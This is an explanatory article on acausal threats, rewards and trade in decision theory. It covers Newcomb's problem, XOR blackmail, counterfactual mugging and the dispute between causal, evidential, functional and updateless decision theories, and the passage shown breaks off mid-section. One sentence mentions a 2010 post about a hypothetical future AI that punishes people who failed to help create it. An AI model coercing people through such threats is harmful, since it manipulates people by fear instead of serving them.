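# Acausal threats and rewards from hypothetical agents in decision theory

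## What are acausal threats and rewards?

An acausal threat is an agent's disposition to harm someone unless they comply, which works only through that person's own reasoning about the disposition. The agent sends no message, so the target has to work out alone that the agent would harm them for refusing. An acausal reward works the same way, with a benefit for complying instead of harm for refusing. The subject belongs to decision theory, the study of what a rational agent should choose, and grew out of puzzles from the 1960s about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice. Philosophers disagree over whether such incentives give anyone a reason to act. Those who think they do must also decide how seriously to take an agent that may not exist.

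### Utility, dominance and policy

An outcome's utility measures how much an agent prefers it to the alternatives. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014) defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Her utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying, and −2 for failing without studying. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

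She might argue that studying is pointless. If she is going to pass, not studying gives her 5 rather than 1. If she is going to fail, not studying gives her −2 rather than −8. This is an argument from dominance, since one act dominates another when it gives a better outcome whatever the state of the world. It is a bad argument here because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states do not depend on the act, and much of the dispute over acausal incentives is about what "depend" should mean.

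A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation an agent might face, such as never paying blackmailers. It differs from a single act, such as paying a particular blackmailer. The difference matters when someone forecasts the agent's behaviour, because the forecaster can respond to the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never occur.

### Threats that nobody delivers

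An acausal threat involves no communication, and the being that makes it predicts how its target will respond instead of waiting to see. A kidnapper, by contrast, has to tell the family what he wants and what he will do if they refuse, then wait to see whether they pay. Suppose someone thinks about a distant being she will never meet, concludes that it can predict her behaviour and would punish those it expects to defy it, and changes her plans to comply. The threat has succeeded solely through her own reasoning. If she had never considered the being, or had been unable to work out what it wanted, she would have had no reason to comply, and the being would have gained nothing from its readiness to punish.

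Acausal trade is the cooperative counterpart of an acausal threat. The entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, defines it as a situation in which two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, although they may have no means of communicating and no direct evidence that the other exists. The entry adds that ordinary bargaining can be analysed in the same way, by asking which decision-making algorithm would do best across all the environments an agent might find itself in, weighted by their probability. Some of those environments contain people who make ordinary threats and promises. An ordinary threat and an acausal one can therefore have identical payoffs, but the target of the acausal threat lacks the evidence that a kidnapper's note provides.

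### Two standard problems

Newcomb's problem has the simplest structure. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it expected the player to take that box alone. The player knows all of this.

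| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes gives $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever it contains, and the player can no longer change its contents. Schwarz imagines a friend who has looked inside and can signal which choice would be better. The friend would always signal "both", so the player might as well take both without waiting for the signal. Yet nearly everyone who takes both boxes gets only $1,000, while nearly everyone who takes just the opaque box gets $1 million. If the player is 95% confident in the prediction, the average payoffs are $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both. The puzzle is that two respectable principles of choice lead to opposite decisions.

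In Newcomb's problem, the $1 million is a reward for people the predictor expects to leave the $1,000 behind. The problem would involve a threat instead if the predictor emptied the bank account of anyone it expected to take both boxes.

The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy replaces the predictor with a second player who also makes a choice. The two players are isolated from each other, and each must cooperate or defect. They have identical minds and information, face the same situation, and care only about their own scores.

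| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 10 each | 0 for you, 15 for the copy |
| You defect | 15 for you, 0 for the copy | 1 each |

Defecting dominates, since 15 beats 10 and 1 beats 0. But the two players reason alike, so if one accepts this argument, the other will too, and each will get 1 instead of the 10 they could have had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978 and David Lewis in 1979 observed that a dilemma between such psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each player. The twin's move corresponds to the contents of the box, because your choice is evidence of it but does not cause it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* calls both cases "Newcomblike problems", in which a decision correlates with outside events that it does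 not physically cause.

### Predicted, simulated or merely imagined

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has information about the player. In Schwarz's version, a demon scans the player's brain the night before and finishes its prediction before the player begins to deliberate. The prediction doesn't have to involve anything like a second player, since a good enough theory of human psychology would be enough.

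A simulator gets its forecast by running the player's mind, or something close to it, and watching what happens. In the version of the problem that computer scientist Gary Drescher gave in his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, the benefactor takes a detailed snapshot of the player's surroundings and runs it forward faster than real time. Drescher admitted that this is physically a bit implausible, but he saw no logical obstacle so long as the simulator does not have to simulate itself. This is one reason for the box to be opaque. If the player could learn the result of the simulation, she might act on it, and the simulation would then have to contain its own result. A simulation this good also leaves the person deliberating unsure whether she is the original or the copy, which gives her a different reason to care what the simulator wants.

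Someone who has merely imagined an agent has no scan, track record or box on the table as evidence about it. Armstrong's *Acausal trade* begins with a similar model, in which agents sit in separate rooms, each existing with some probability and acting only in its own room. Any of them may give up some of what it values to increase what the others value, but they never interact, so each can rely only on its own reasoning about who else might exist. Even if I can model some being, that is no reason to think it can model me. I may stipulate that it can, but that only makes my description more detailed, and so less likely to fit anything that exists.

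One being can occupy more than one of these positions. For example, a distant civilisation that someone has only imagined might, if it exists, be simulating that person.

### What an acausal incentive needs

For an acausal threat or reward to give someone a reason to act, four things have to hold:

1. The other agent exists.
2. It can predict the person's choice.
3. What it does depends on that prediction.
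4. The person can tell that it does.

Newcomb's problem stipulates all four conditions. The copy's dilemma provides nearly as much. The copy need not predict anything, but because the two minds are the same, their choices are linked as tightly as any prediction could link them. Someone worrying about an imagined agent has to supply all four conditions themselves.

The LessWrong entry suggests that an agent should estimate how likely each of its possible partners is to exist and scale its efforts on their behalf to match. Cooperation also depends on the parties' ability to predict each other. According to the entry, if one party isn't intelligent enough to see why it should cooperate, and the other is intelligent enough to notice this, neither will cooperate. Even a being that could predict a person perfectly might have no motive to act on its prediction. If it would treat her the same whatever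 it foresaw, she would gain nothing by complying. The person must also be able to tell what the being would punish. If she thinks it equally likely to punish compliance and refusal, she has no reason to choose one over the other, even if the being has in fact decided which it will punish.

### A test for when complying pays

These requirements can be put into one inequality. Let p be the probability that the agent exists, H the size of the harm it would inflict and c the cost of complying. Suppose that, if the agent exists, the harm follows with probability r when the target refuses and with the lower probability s when she complies. Refusing has an expected cost of p × r × H. Complying has an expected cost of p × s × H + c. Write Δ, the dependence, for the difference r − s. Then complying is the cheaper course exactly when

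p × Δ × H > c.

For a reward, H is the size of the benefit and Δ is how much complying raises the chance of getting it. The formula assumes that the target incurs c whether or not the agent exists, and that her choice does not change p.

Suppose an agent has a one in a thousand chance of existing. If it exists, it harms those who refuse with probability 0.9 and those who comply with probability 0.1, so Δ is 0.8. If the harm is 10,000 units and the loss from complying is 5, the left-hand side is 0.001 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 8, which is more than 5, so the target should comply. If she decides that the agent is a worse predictor than she thought, and Δ drops to 0.4, the product drops to 4 and she should refuse. With Δ at 0.8, she should refuse any such agent whose probability of existing is below 1 in 1,600.

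Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The predictor certainly exists, so p is 1. Complying means taking only one box, which costs the $1,000 in the other, and H is the $1 million. A predictor that is right with probability a fills the box with probability a for those who take one box and 1 − a for those who take both, so Δ is 2a − 1. Complying therefore pays when a exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

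John Q (2016), in *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory*, focused instead on p, the probability that such a superbeing exists at all. If p were 1 in 10, he thought he should obviously cultivate a disposition to take only one box, for an expected gain of a tenth of a million. He would bear the burden of becoming that sort of person even if no superbeing ever appeared.

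H is suspect because it has no upper limit, and whoever imagines the agent also chooses how large the harm is. If a critic argues that the agent is ten times less likely than supposed, a proponent can compensate by imagining ten times as much harm.

A deeper problem with Δ is that people disagree about what it measures. Robert Nozick, who introduced Newcomb's problem in print, illustrated the difficulty in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also produces a scholarly temperament. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing scholarship would show that he probably has the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice changes the son's estimate of who his father was but not who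 his father was. People disagree about whether a finished prediction is like the father or like the student's exam. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, so Δ is zero once the prediction has been made. Rival theories measure the dependence differently, and by their measures it is often large.

### Where the idea came from

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem around 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, which he later called the most consequential he had attended. He published it in 1969. Martin Gardner then presented it in *Scientific American*, and Nozick went through the first 148 letters from readers who tried to solve it. Eighty-nine would take one box, 37 would take both, and the rest proposed to cheat or held that the set-up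 was impossible. Many of the one-boxers had worked out the 0.5005 threshold themselves and could not see why the problem was controversial.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended the question from predictors to other reasoners. In a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he described inviting twenty friends to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against all the others, without consulting anyone. Each player would have received $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter argued that if there is a rational answer, it is the same for everyone, just as two children who separately divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. A rational player should therefore compare only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike, and cooperate, even if the others' answers are already in sealed envelopes. He called reasoners "superrational"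 if they think this way and count on one another to do so.

Fourteen of his friends defected, earning $43 each, and six cooperated, earning $15 each. The six cooperators are weak support for his view, because one had tossed a coin and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Twenty of his acquaintances are not a representative sample of people, but the result does suggest that intelligence and a shared predicament are not enough to make people's choices correlate, so Δ may be small between real people.

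Meanwhile, philosophers were considering agents that are exactly alike. Leslie (1991) imagined a person with an exact double in another part of the universe and coined the term "quasi-causing" for ensuring that the double does something by doing it oneself. For example, the person can have a bird killed there by throwing a stone at the corresponding bird here.

Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, set both problems within a mechanical picture of the world, in which choosing is a kind of computation and can be real even if its result was fixed all along. In a talk three years later, he concluded that it can make sense to act for the sake of something one's action cannot cause. He also loosened Hofstadter's symmetry, since the person I help need not be the one whose help I hope for, as long as my choice mirrors somebody's. Drescher conceded that he knew of no satisfactory account of how far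 this extends to people of limited rationality, and pointed to work then in progress by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI.

Much of that discussion took place on LessWrong from 2009 onwards, where users extended the idea to hypothetical agents. Hofstadter's players knew that nineteen others had received the same letter, but in the LessWrong entry on acausal trade, which the EA Forum's *Acausal trade* dates to March 2012, neither party has to know that the other is real. Nor do the parties need to resemble each other or want the same things. A user called Roko had already applied the idea to threats in a 2010 post about a future AI that might punish people who had failed to help create it.

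## Which decision theories respond to an agent that only predicts you?

An incentive that depends only on a finished prediction can give an agent a reason to act under evidential decision theory (EDT), functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), but not under causal decision theory (CDT). Supporters of the first three disagree about which predictions matter, and therefore about which threats and rewards give an agent a reason to act. Each theory measures the dependence, Δ, differently.

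### Four formulas

Under all four theories, a rational agent maximises expected utility. The probabilities used to calculate it differ because the theories disagree about what an agent should hold fixed when she imagines an act she may not perform. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) wrote EDT, CDT and their own FDT in a common notation, which also fits UDT. Let a be an act, x what the agent has observed and V the utility of the outcome. E[V | …] is the average value of V given whatever follows the bar.

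- EDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | x, a].
- CDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | x, do(a)].
- FDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(x) = a)].
- UDT: choose the policy π that maximises E₀[V | π], then do whatever π prescribes for x.

EDT uses ordinary conditional probability. The agent treats her act as evidence and asks how well off she can expect to be, given that she performs it. Any correlation between the act and the outcome counts, whatever explains it. Her Δ is the probability of harm given that she refuses minus the probability of harm given that she complies.

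The "do" in CDT's formula is an operator that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. It sets the act to a, recalculates everything the act causes and leaves everything else unchanged. Today's act does not cause yesterday's prediction, so the prediction stays fixed and Δ is zero.

FDT applies the same operator to a mathematical fact, the output of the agent's decision function, instead of a physical act. This function is the rule that turns her beliefs and aims into a choice. She imagines it giving the output a, and everything that computes or models it changing to match. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to show 7336, but it would be odd to imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of them. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence". If both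 calculators are also pink, their colours are merely correlated, since changing the colour of one would not change the colour of the other. Under FDT, Δ counts only subjunctive dependence. Levinstein and Soares later defended the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020).

UDT originated in Wei Dai's 2009 LessWrong posts. The average E₀ uses the probabilities the agent had before she observed anything, and she never updates them. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes two versions. In UDT1, the agent picks an output for the input she has received, while in Dai's improved UDT1.1 she picks the entire map from inputs to outputs. Here Δ is how much the harm depends on her whole policy.

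FDT is closely related to UDT. An FDT agent uses her observation x only to determine which of her outputs to vary, and doesn't condition on it. She can therefore suppose that if she were disposed to act differently, she would have observed something else. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that ranges over policies, which is even closer to UDT, but they say the difference doesn't affect their examples.

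### Newcomb's problem at 99% accuracy

Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time. An EDT agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from taking one box and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 from taking both, so she takes one box. Her Δ is 0.98. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the first figure as $999,000.)

A CDT agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever choice she makes, so she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. An FDT agent gets the same two figures as the EDT agent, because she imagines the predictor's model of her giving the same output she does. A UDT agent also gets these figures, by comparing a policy of taking one box with a policy of taking both.

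*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) considers an agent who chooses the probability with which she takes both boxes. As she raises it, the predictor becomes more likely to expect her to take both and to leave the opaque box empty. She does best never to take both if the rate of that increase is always above the ratio of the small prize to the large one, and to take both every time if the rate is always below it. In other cases, the best plan can be to mix the two choices.

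An EDT agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above the 0.5005 threshold. Whether an FDT agent should do the same when the accuracy is barely above that depends on how the predictor made its prediction.

### XOR blackmail

In the traditional case against EDT, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of its carriers a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent who enjoys smoking still abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke, since the lesion does not model anyone's decision. The case resembles Nozick's example of a son who takes up baseball to avoid evidence that he has inherited a gene.

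Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless advise philosophers to drop this example. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking would not correlate with the lesion. An agent who notices her own craving also has evidence of the lesion before she decides, so she learns nothing more about it by abstaining.

They preferred a problem that Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015, which neither reply resolves. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not pay. She receives the letter, which explains this rule.

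An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying means that her house is sound and refusing means that it has termites. Her Δ is therefore 1, and the harm is $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses because paying would not remove any termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because she thinks changing her output would change whether the letter arrived but would not affect the termites.

If one house in a hundred has termites, people who refuse to pay lose an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. People who pay lose that $10,000 plus an average of 0.99 × $1,000 = $990, because they get a letter whenever their house has no termites. A UDT agent compares these averages and refuses to pay.

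The predictor has no power over the thing a person fears, so strictly speaking it doesn't threaten her. She can still lose money to it if she treats every correlation as a means of control. Her paying is evidence that what she fears is false, and she mistakenly believes that paying makes it false.

### Counterfactual mugging

UDT gives a different answer from CDT and EDT in counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009. In LessWrong's version, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You hear about the arrangement only after the coin lands tails.

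According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay. For the CDT agent, the only effect of paying is to lose $100. The EDT agent already knows the coin came up tails, so paying would be evidence only that she is poorer. The wiki calls the verdict of timeless decision theory, FDT's forerunner, undefined.

A UDT agent pays. She evaluates policies using the probabilities she held before the coin toss, so paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth $0. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes two universes of equal weight, one for heads and one for tails, and a single decision that affects both. Learning which universe she is in does not change her decision, because she does not update on it. FDT's formula gives the same answer because the agent compares possible outputs for tails without conditioning on the coin having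 landed tails.

People's intuitions about whether to pay depend on how the problem is described. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued that most people say they would pay if Omega regularly made such offers. But repeated offers change the problem, because paying now would earn a reputation that brings in money later. According to the LessWrong Wiki, even a CDT agent would then seem to have a reason to pay. Nesov cited a maxim popular on LessWrong, that rationalists should win, which could equally support keeping the $100.

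### Mechanical blackmail

Mechanical blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares also took from the 2015 paper, has the same structure but involves a threat. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it were published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. Because publication would hurt her too, she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim receives the blackmail letter.

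CDT and EDT agents pay, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent refuses, because if her decision function output "refuse", a perfect predictor would never have started the program.

The argument holds even if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then loses 0.0009 × 1,000,000 = $900 on average, while a policy of paying loses $1,000 every time. The FDT agent therefore refuses even after receiving the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that the information will come out. With an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would lose $1,100 on average, and the agent would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011%, but the break-even rate is 0.1%.) She refuses in the first case because refusing loses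 less on average, not because she follows a general rule against giving in to threats.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy | Δ = 0, takes both boxes | Δ = 0.98, takes one box | Δ = 0.98, takes one box |
| XOR blackmail | Δ = 0, refuses | Δ = 1, pays | Δ = 0, refuses |
| Counterfactual mugging | Δ = 0, refuses | Δ = 0, refuses | Δ = 0.5, pays |
| Mechanical blackmail, 0.09% error | Δ = 1, pays | Δ = 1, pays | Δ = 0.0009, refuses |

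Each verdict follows from the inequality p × Δ × H > c, with p = 1 in every case. In the counterfactual mugging, the UDT agent's expected cost is $50 rather than $100 because her policy makes her pay only half the time.

### Can a predictor take money from a CDT agent?

Defenders of CDT usually reply to the complaint that two-boxers end up poor by saying that the CDT agent makes the best of the boxes in front of her, and that the predictor decided what to put in them. She also leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 more than she brought. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) therefore looked for a case in which a CDT agent gives up money she could have kept.

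A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Both parties believe her prediction is accurate with probability 0.75.

An EDT agent reasons that whichever box she buys will contain the money with probability 0.25. Buying has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so she declines.

A CDT agent works from her beliefs about what the seller predicted. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted she would buy neither box, box 1 and box 2, respectively. Each box contains money unless the seller predicted she would buy it, so the chance of money is p₀ + p₂ for box 1 and p₀ + p₁ for box 2. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two chances add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. Her expected gain from buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3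 − $1 = $0.50, so she buys a box. As soon as she has paid, she can see that it is probably empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turned this average loss into a certain one. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The CDT agent forecasts her own choice on Tuesday as she would any other event, expects to lose $0.25 on average, and pays the $0.20 to avoid it. She could have kept all her money by declining both offers.

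The seller needs very little accuracy to profit, so it is a weak defence to say that nobody could predict a CDT agent this well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The CDT agent still values one of them at $1.05 or more, while the seller pays out only 0.45 × 2.10 = $0.945 on average for each dollar she takes. People are evidently predictable to that extent, since Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

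A buyer would do better with a coin toss that the seller could not predict. However, a CDT agent never strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing the box she thinks more valuable, and a seller who could see her toss it could empty both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares raised a related complaint about CDT, using a case in which Death has promised to meet an agent in whichever of two cities it predicts she will be in. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she already believes she has an even chance of escape. She would therefore refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin, even though only the coin could actually give her that chance.

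Some revised versions of CDT avoid losing money to the seller. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer might hold a range of probabilities instead of a single set, and judge each option by the least favorable of them. She would then decline both boxes from the seller and still take both in Newcomb's problem. Their argument therefore counts against orthodox CDT more than against causal reasoning in general. An orthodox CDT agent ignores predictions that have already been made, which makes her immune to threats that rest on them, but she can still lose money to a predictor that sells to her.

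### Acts or policies

FDT agents do best across these cases if the standard is average wealth. Critics reject that standard, or at least doubt that it favours FDT.

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published part of his report in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagined someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people's choices extremely reliably, and the victim is certain never to face such a situation again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because people who refuse rarely attract blackmail. Schwarz found this insane, since the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He also admitted that neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises.

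In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) describes a case in which you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so no one will predict you again. An FDT agent takes Left. MacAskill argues that this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, which he considers a minimal constraint on any decision theory. It requires an agent who knows for certain what each act will bring to take the one with the highest utility.

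Abram Demski, a decision theorist who had commented on MacAskill's draft, defended taking Left by considering the problem from before the prediction. People who take Left almost never find a bomb there, and people who take Right always pay $100. On those odds, taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Demski argued that a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that we should judge an agent by how she fares across all the situations this process might produce. Another commenter noticed that it is unclear whether the simulated person saw a bomb. If she didn't, then anyone who sees one knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and a UDT agent takes Right like everyone else. The clash arises only if the simulated person also saw a bomb, in which case the person deciding may herself be the simulation.

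The case for judging policies is stronger in less exotic examples where refusing to do so does serious harm. Yudkowsky and Soares used Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take the hitchhiker to the city in return for a sincere promise to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once there, CDT and EDT agents have no reason to pay. They know this beforehand, so they cannot promise sincerely, and the driver leaves them to die. Either agent would gladly have bound herself to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to act as though one had. Some causal decision theorists reply that whether to bind oneself and whether to pay are questions that arise at different times and can have different answers.

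Schwarz thought agents could get the advantages of a policy in other ways. A CDT agent with enough pride to prefer mutual ruin to paying a blackmailer also deters blackmail, and one who cares about her twin cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. MacAskill proposed applying CDT to acts and characters separately, so that being the kind of person who refuses blackmail can be right even though refusing is wrong. Neither proposal reproduces FDT exactly, since a character formed today cannot cause a prediction made yesterday.

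The claim that FDT agents do better also depends on which problems count. Yudkowsky and Soares restricted it to "fair" problems, in which an agent's payoff depends on what she does and not on how she decides. They could not define the class precisely. For example, if someone punishes anyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would, the punishment depends only on behaviour, but that agent always loses. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reader replied that one can build a world to punish the followers of any theory.

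That reply does not answer a case from Schwarz that involves no punishment. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having a child, he would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. He follows FDT too, so he has the child. A CDT agent in his position would not have the child and would have a better life.

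*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) calls this debate an impasse. It suggests that theories like FDT are theories of commitment, which attempt a different task from academic decision theory. This explains why the two sides talk past each other, but it doesn't settle whether someone who receives a blackmail letter should pay.

### When is a prediction more than a correlation?

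FDT must also distinguish predictors, which depend on an agent's decision function, from mere correlates, which do not. MacAskill pointed out that many predictors would count as mere correlates. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor might know only where you come from. Her reasoning involves nothing that resembles your decision function, so an FDT agent should apparently take both boxes. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) reaches the same tentative conclusion about a predictor that sorts people into categories.

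That paper also arranges four problems in a series. In the first, a lesion affects people's desire to smoke, and in the second, a lesion affects their decision rule. The third is a Newcomb problem in which every participant gets the same prediction, and the fourth is the standard Newcomb problem. CDT's opponents agree with its verdict on the first problem, so they should be able to say at which later problem they start to disagree.

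Yudkowsky and Soares allowed for imperfect predictors by noting that a cosmic ray might strike one of the calculators, which would weaken the link between them without removing it. This covers a predictor with a faulty copy of the agent, but not one that never had a copy. Demski suggested that FDT agents could accept taking both boxes when the predictor has no copy. MacAskill answered that FDT would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

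The line FDT draws between prediction and mere correlation may also be arbitrary. MacAskill imagined a physical process that both inclines people to take one box and puts money in it. An FDT agent treats this as a correlation and takes both boxes. If the process gradually became more like a mind making forecasts, some tiny change would make the agent switch to taking only one.

Deciding whether two things run the same algorithm is also difficult. MacAskill described a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means "negative" abroad, but the same function in different notation if it means "positive". He saw no deeper fact that would settle the matter. Demski replied that other theories run into similar trouble when agents are computer programs. For instance, an EDT agent that could prove what it was going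 to do would have difficulty conditioning on doing anything else.

Schwarz objected to having an FDT agent imagine a different output. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so she has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary logic, everything follows from such a falsehood, including that the opaque box contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square. Schwarz wondered why she should not instead suppose that she was the kind of agent who takes one box, which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares conceded that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT was the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They pointed out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. But mathematicians don't know whether it is false, whereas an FDT agent may be nearly certain of her own output and still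 have to imagine a different one.

Under EDT, a threat from a distant or hypothetical agent needs only some correlation between a person's choice and the agent's to bear on her decision. Under FDT, she would need to know whether a mind unlike hers depends on the same function as she does, and nobody has a general way to find out.

### Which prior should an updateless agent use?

UDT avoids some of these difficulties because, in simple problems, one can compare policies without imagining that mathematics is different. Demski argued that it also gives "getting the most utility" a precise meaning: a UDT agent gets the highest expected utility according to her prior, the probabilities she started with. MacAskill doubted that doing best by one's prior was worth much. In his example, someone whose prior was that she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus has since tasted both and found the opposite,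 so surely she should not order by her prior. Demski replied that a good policy already allows for this, since "order whichever I turn out to like" has higher expected utility than "always order avocado" even according to the prior.

The reply works for sandwiches, but it leaves open where the prior comes from. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, which appeared on LessWrong a few weeks after Nesov's post, asked what justifies the 0.5 in the calculation. The coin was an even bet for someone who had not heard how it landed, but you first learn of it when Omega says it came up tails. The exact figure hardly matters here, because paying is the better policy for any prior that gives heads more than 1 chance in 101. It matters more if Omega replaces the coin with a calculation, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. An agent who has done the calculation would then have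 to choose using the probabilities of someone who had not.

The prior can determine how a UDT agent responds to a hypothetical agent. Consider again the being with a one in a thousand chance of existing, where complying meant giving up 5 units and reduced the expected harm by 8. Suppose the target then finds overwhelming evidence that no such being exists. A CDT or EDT agent would stop worrying. A UDT agent would keep using the prior probability of one in a thousand, so her calculation would not change. She should still comply, despite being almost sure that the being does not exist, if the being, in the world where it exists, would act on a forecast of how she responds to this evidence. This is the counterfactual mugging with a threat in place of the reward. A different prior would give a different answer, and UDT itself contains no rule for choosing between priors.

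Infra-Bayesianism is a newer approach in which the agent considers a set of models of the world, rather than a single prior, and plans for the worst of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested such agents on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box. They chose optimally, taking one box when the predictor's accuracy exceeded 55% and both boxes when it was lower. But the agents had full information about the payoffs, so the experiment gives little evidence of how they would treat a being whose existence and wishes were in doubt.

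Wei Dai wrote in 2023 that he had mostly stopped working on decision theory, and listed problems that, as far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved. One was how to define the conditionals that FDT and UDT rely on. Another was how humans should reason about the links between their own decisions and other agents' decisions. UDT lets an agent treat these links as well-defined mathematical problems, which humans cannot do.

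## How could two agents that never interact make a trade?

Two agents that never interact can trade if each one gives because it has worked out that the other will reciprocate. Each could work this out by knowing that they both run the same decision procedure, by simulating the other, or by proving what the other will do. Researchers have made all three methods work for computer programs, but it is much less clear that they could work for people.

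Suppose each agent can spend 1 unit of its own utility to give the other 3.

| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You give | 2 each | −1 for you, 3 for the partner |
| You keep | 3 for you, −1 for the partner | 0 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by keeping, whatever the other does. They can get 2 each instead of nothing only if something makes it unlikely that one gives while the other keeps.

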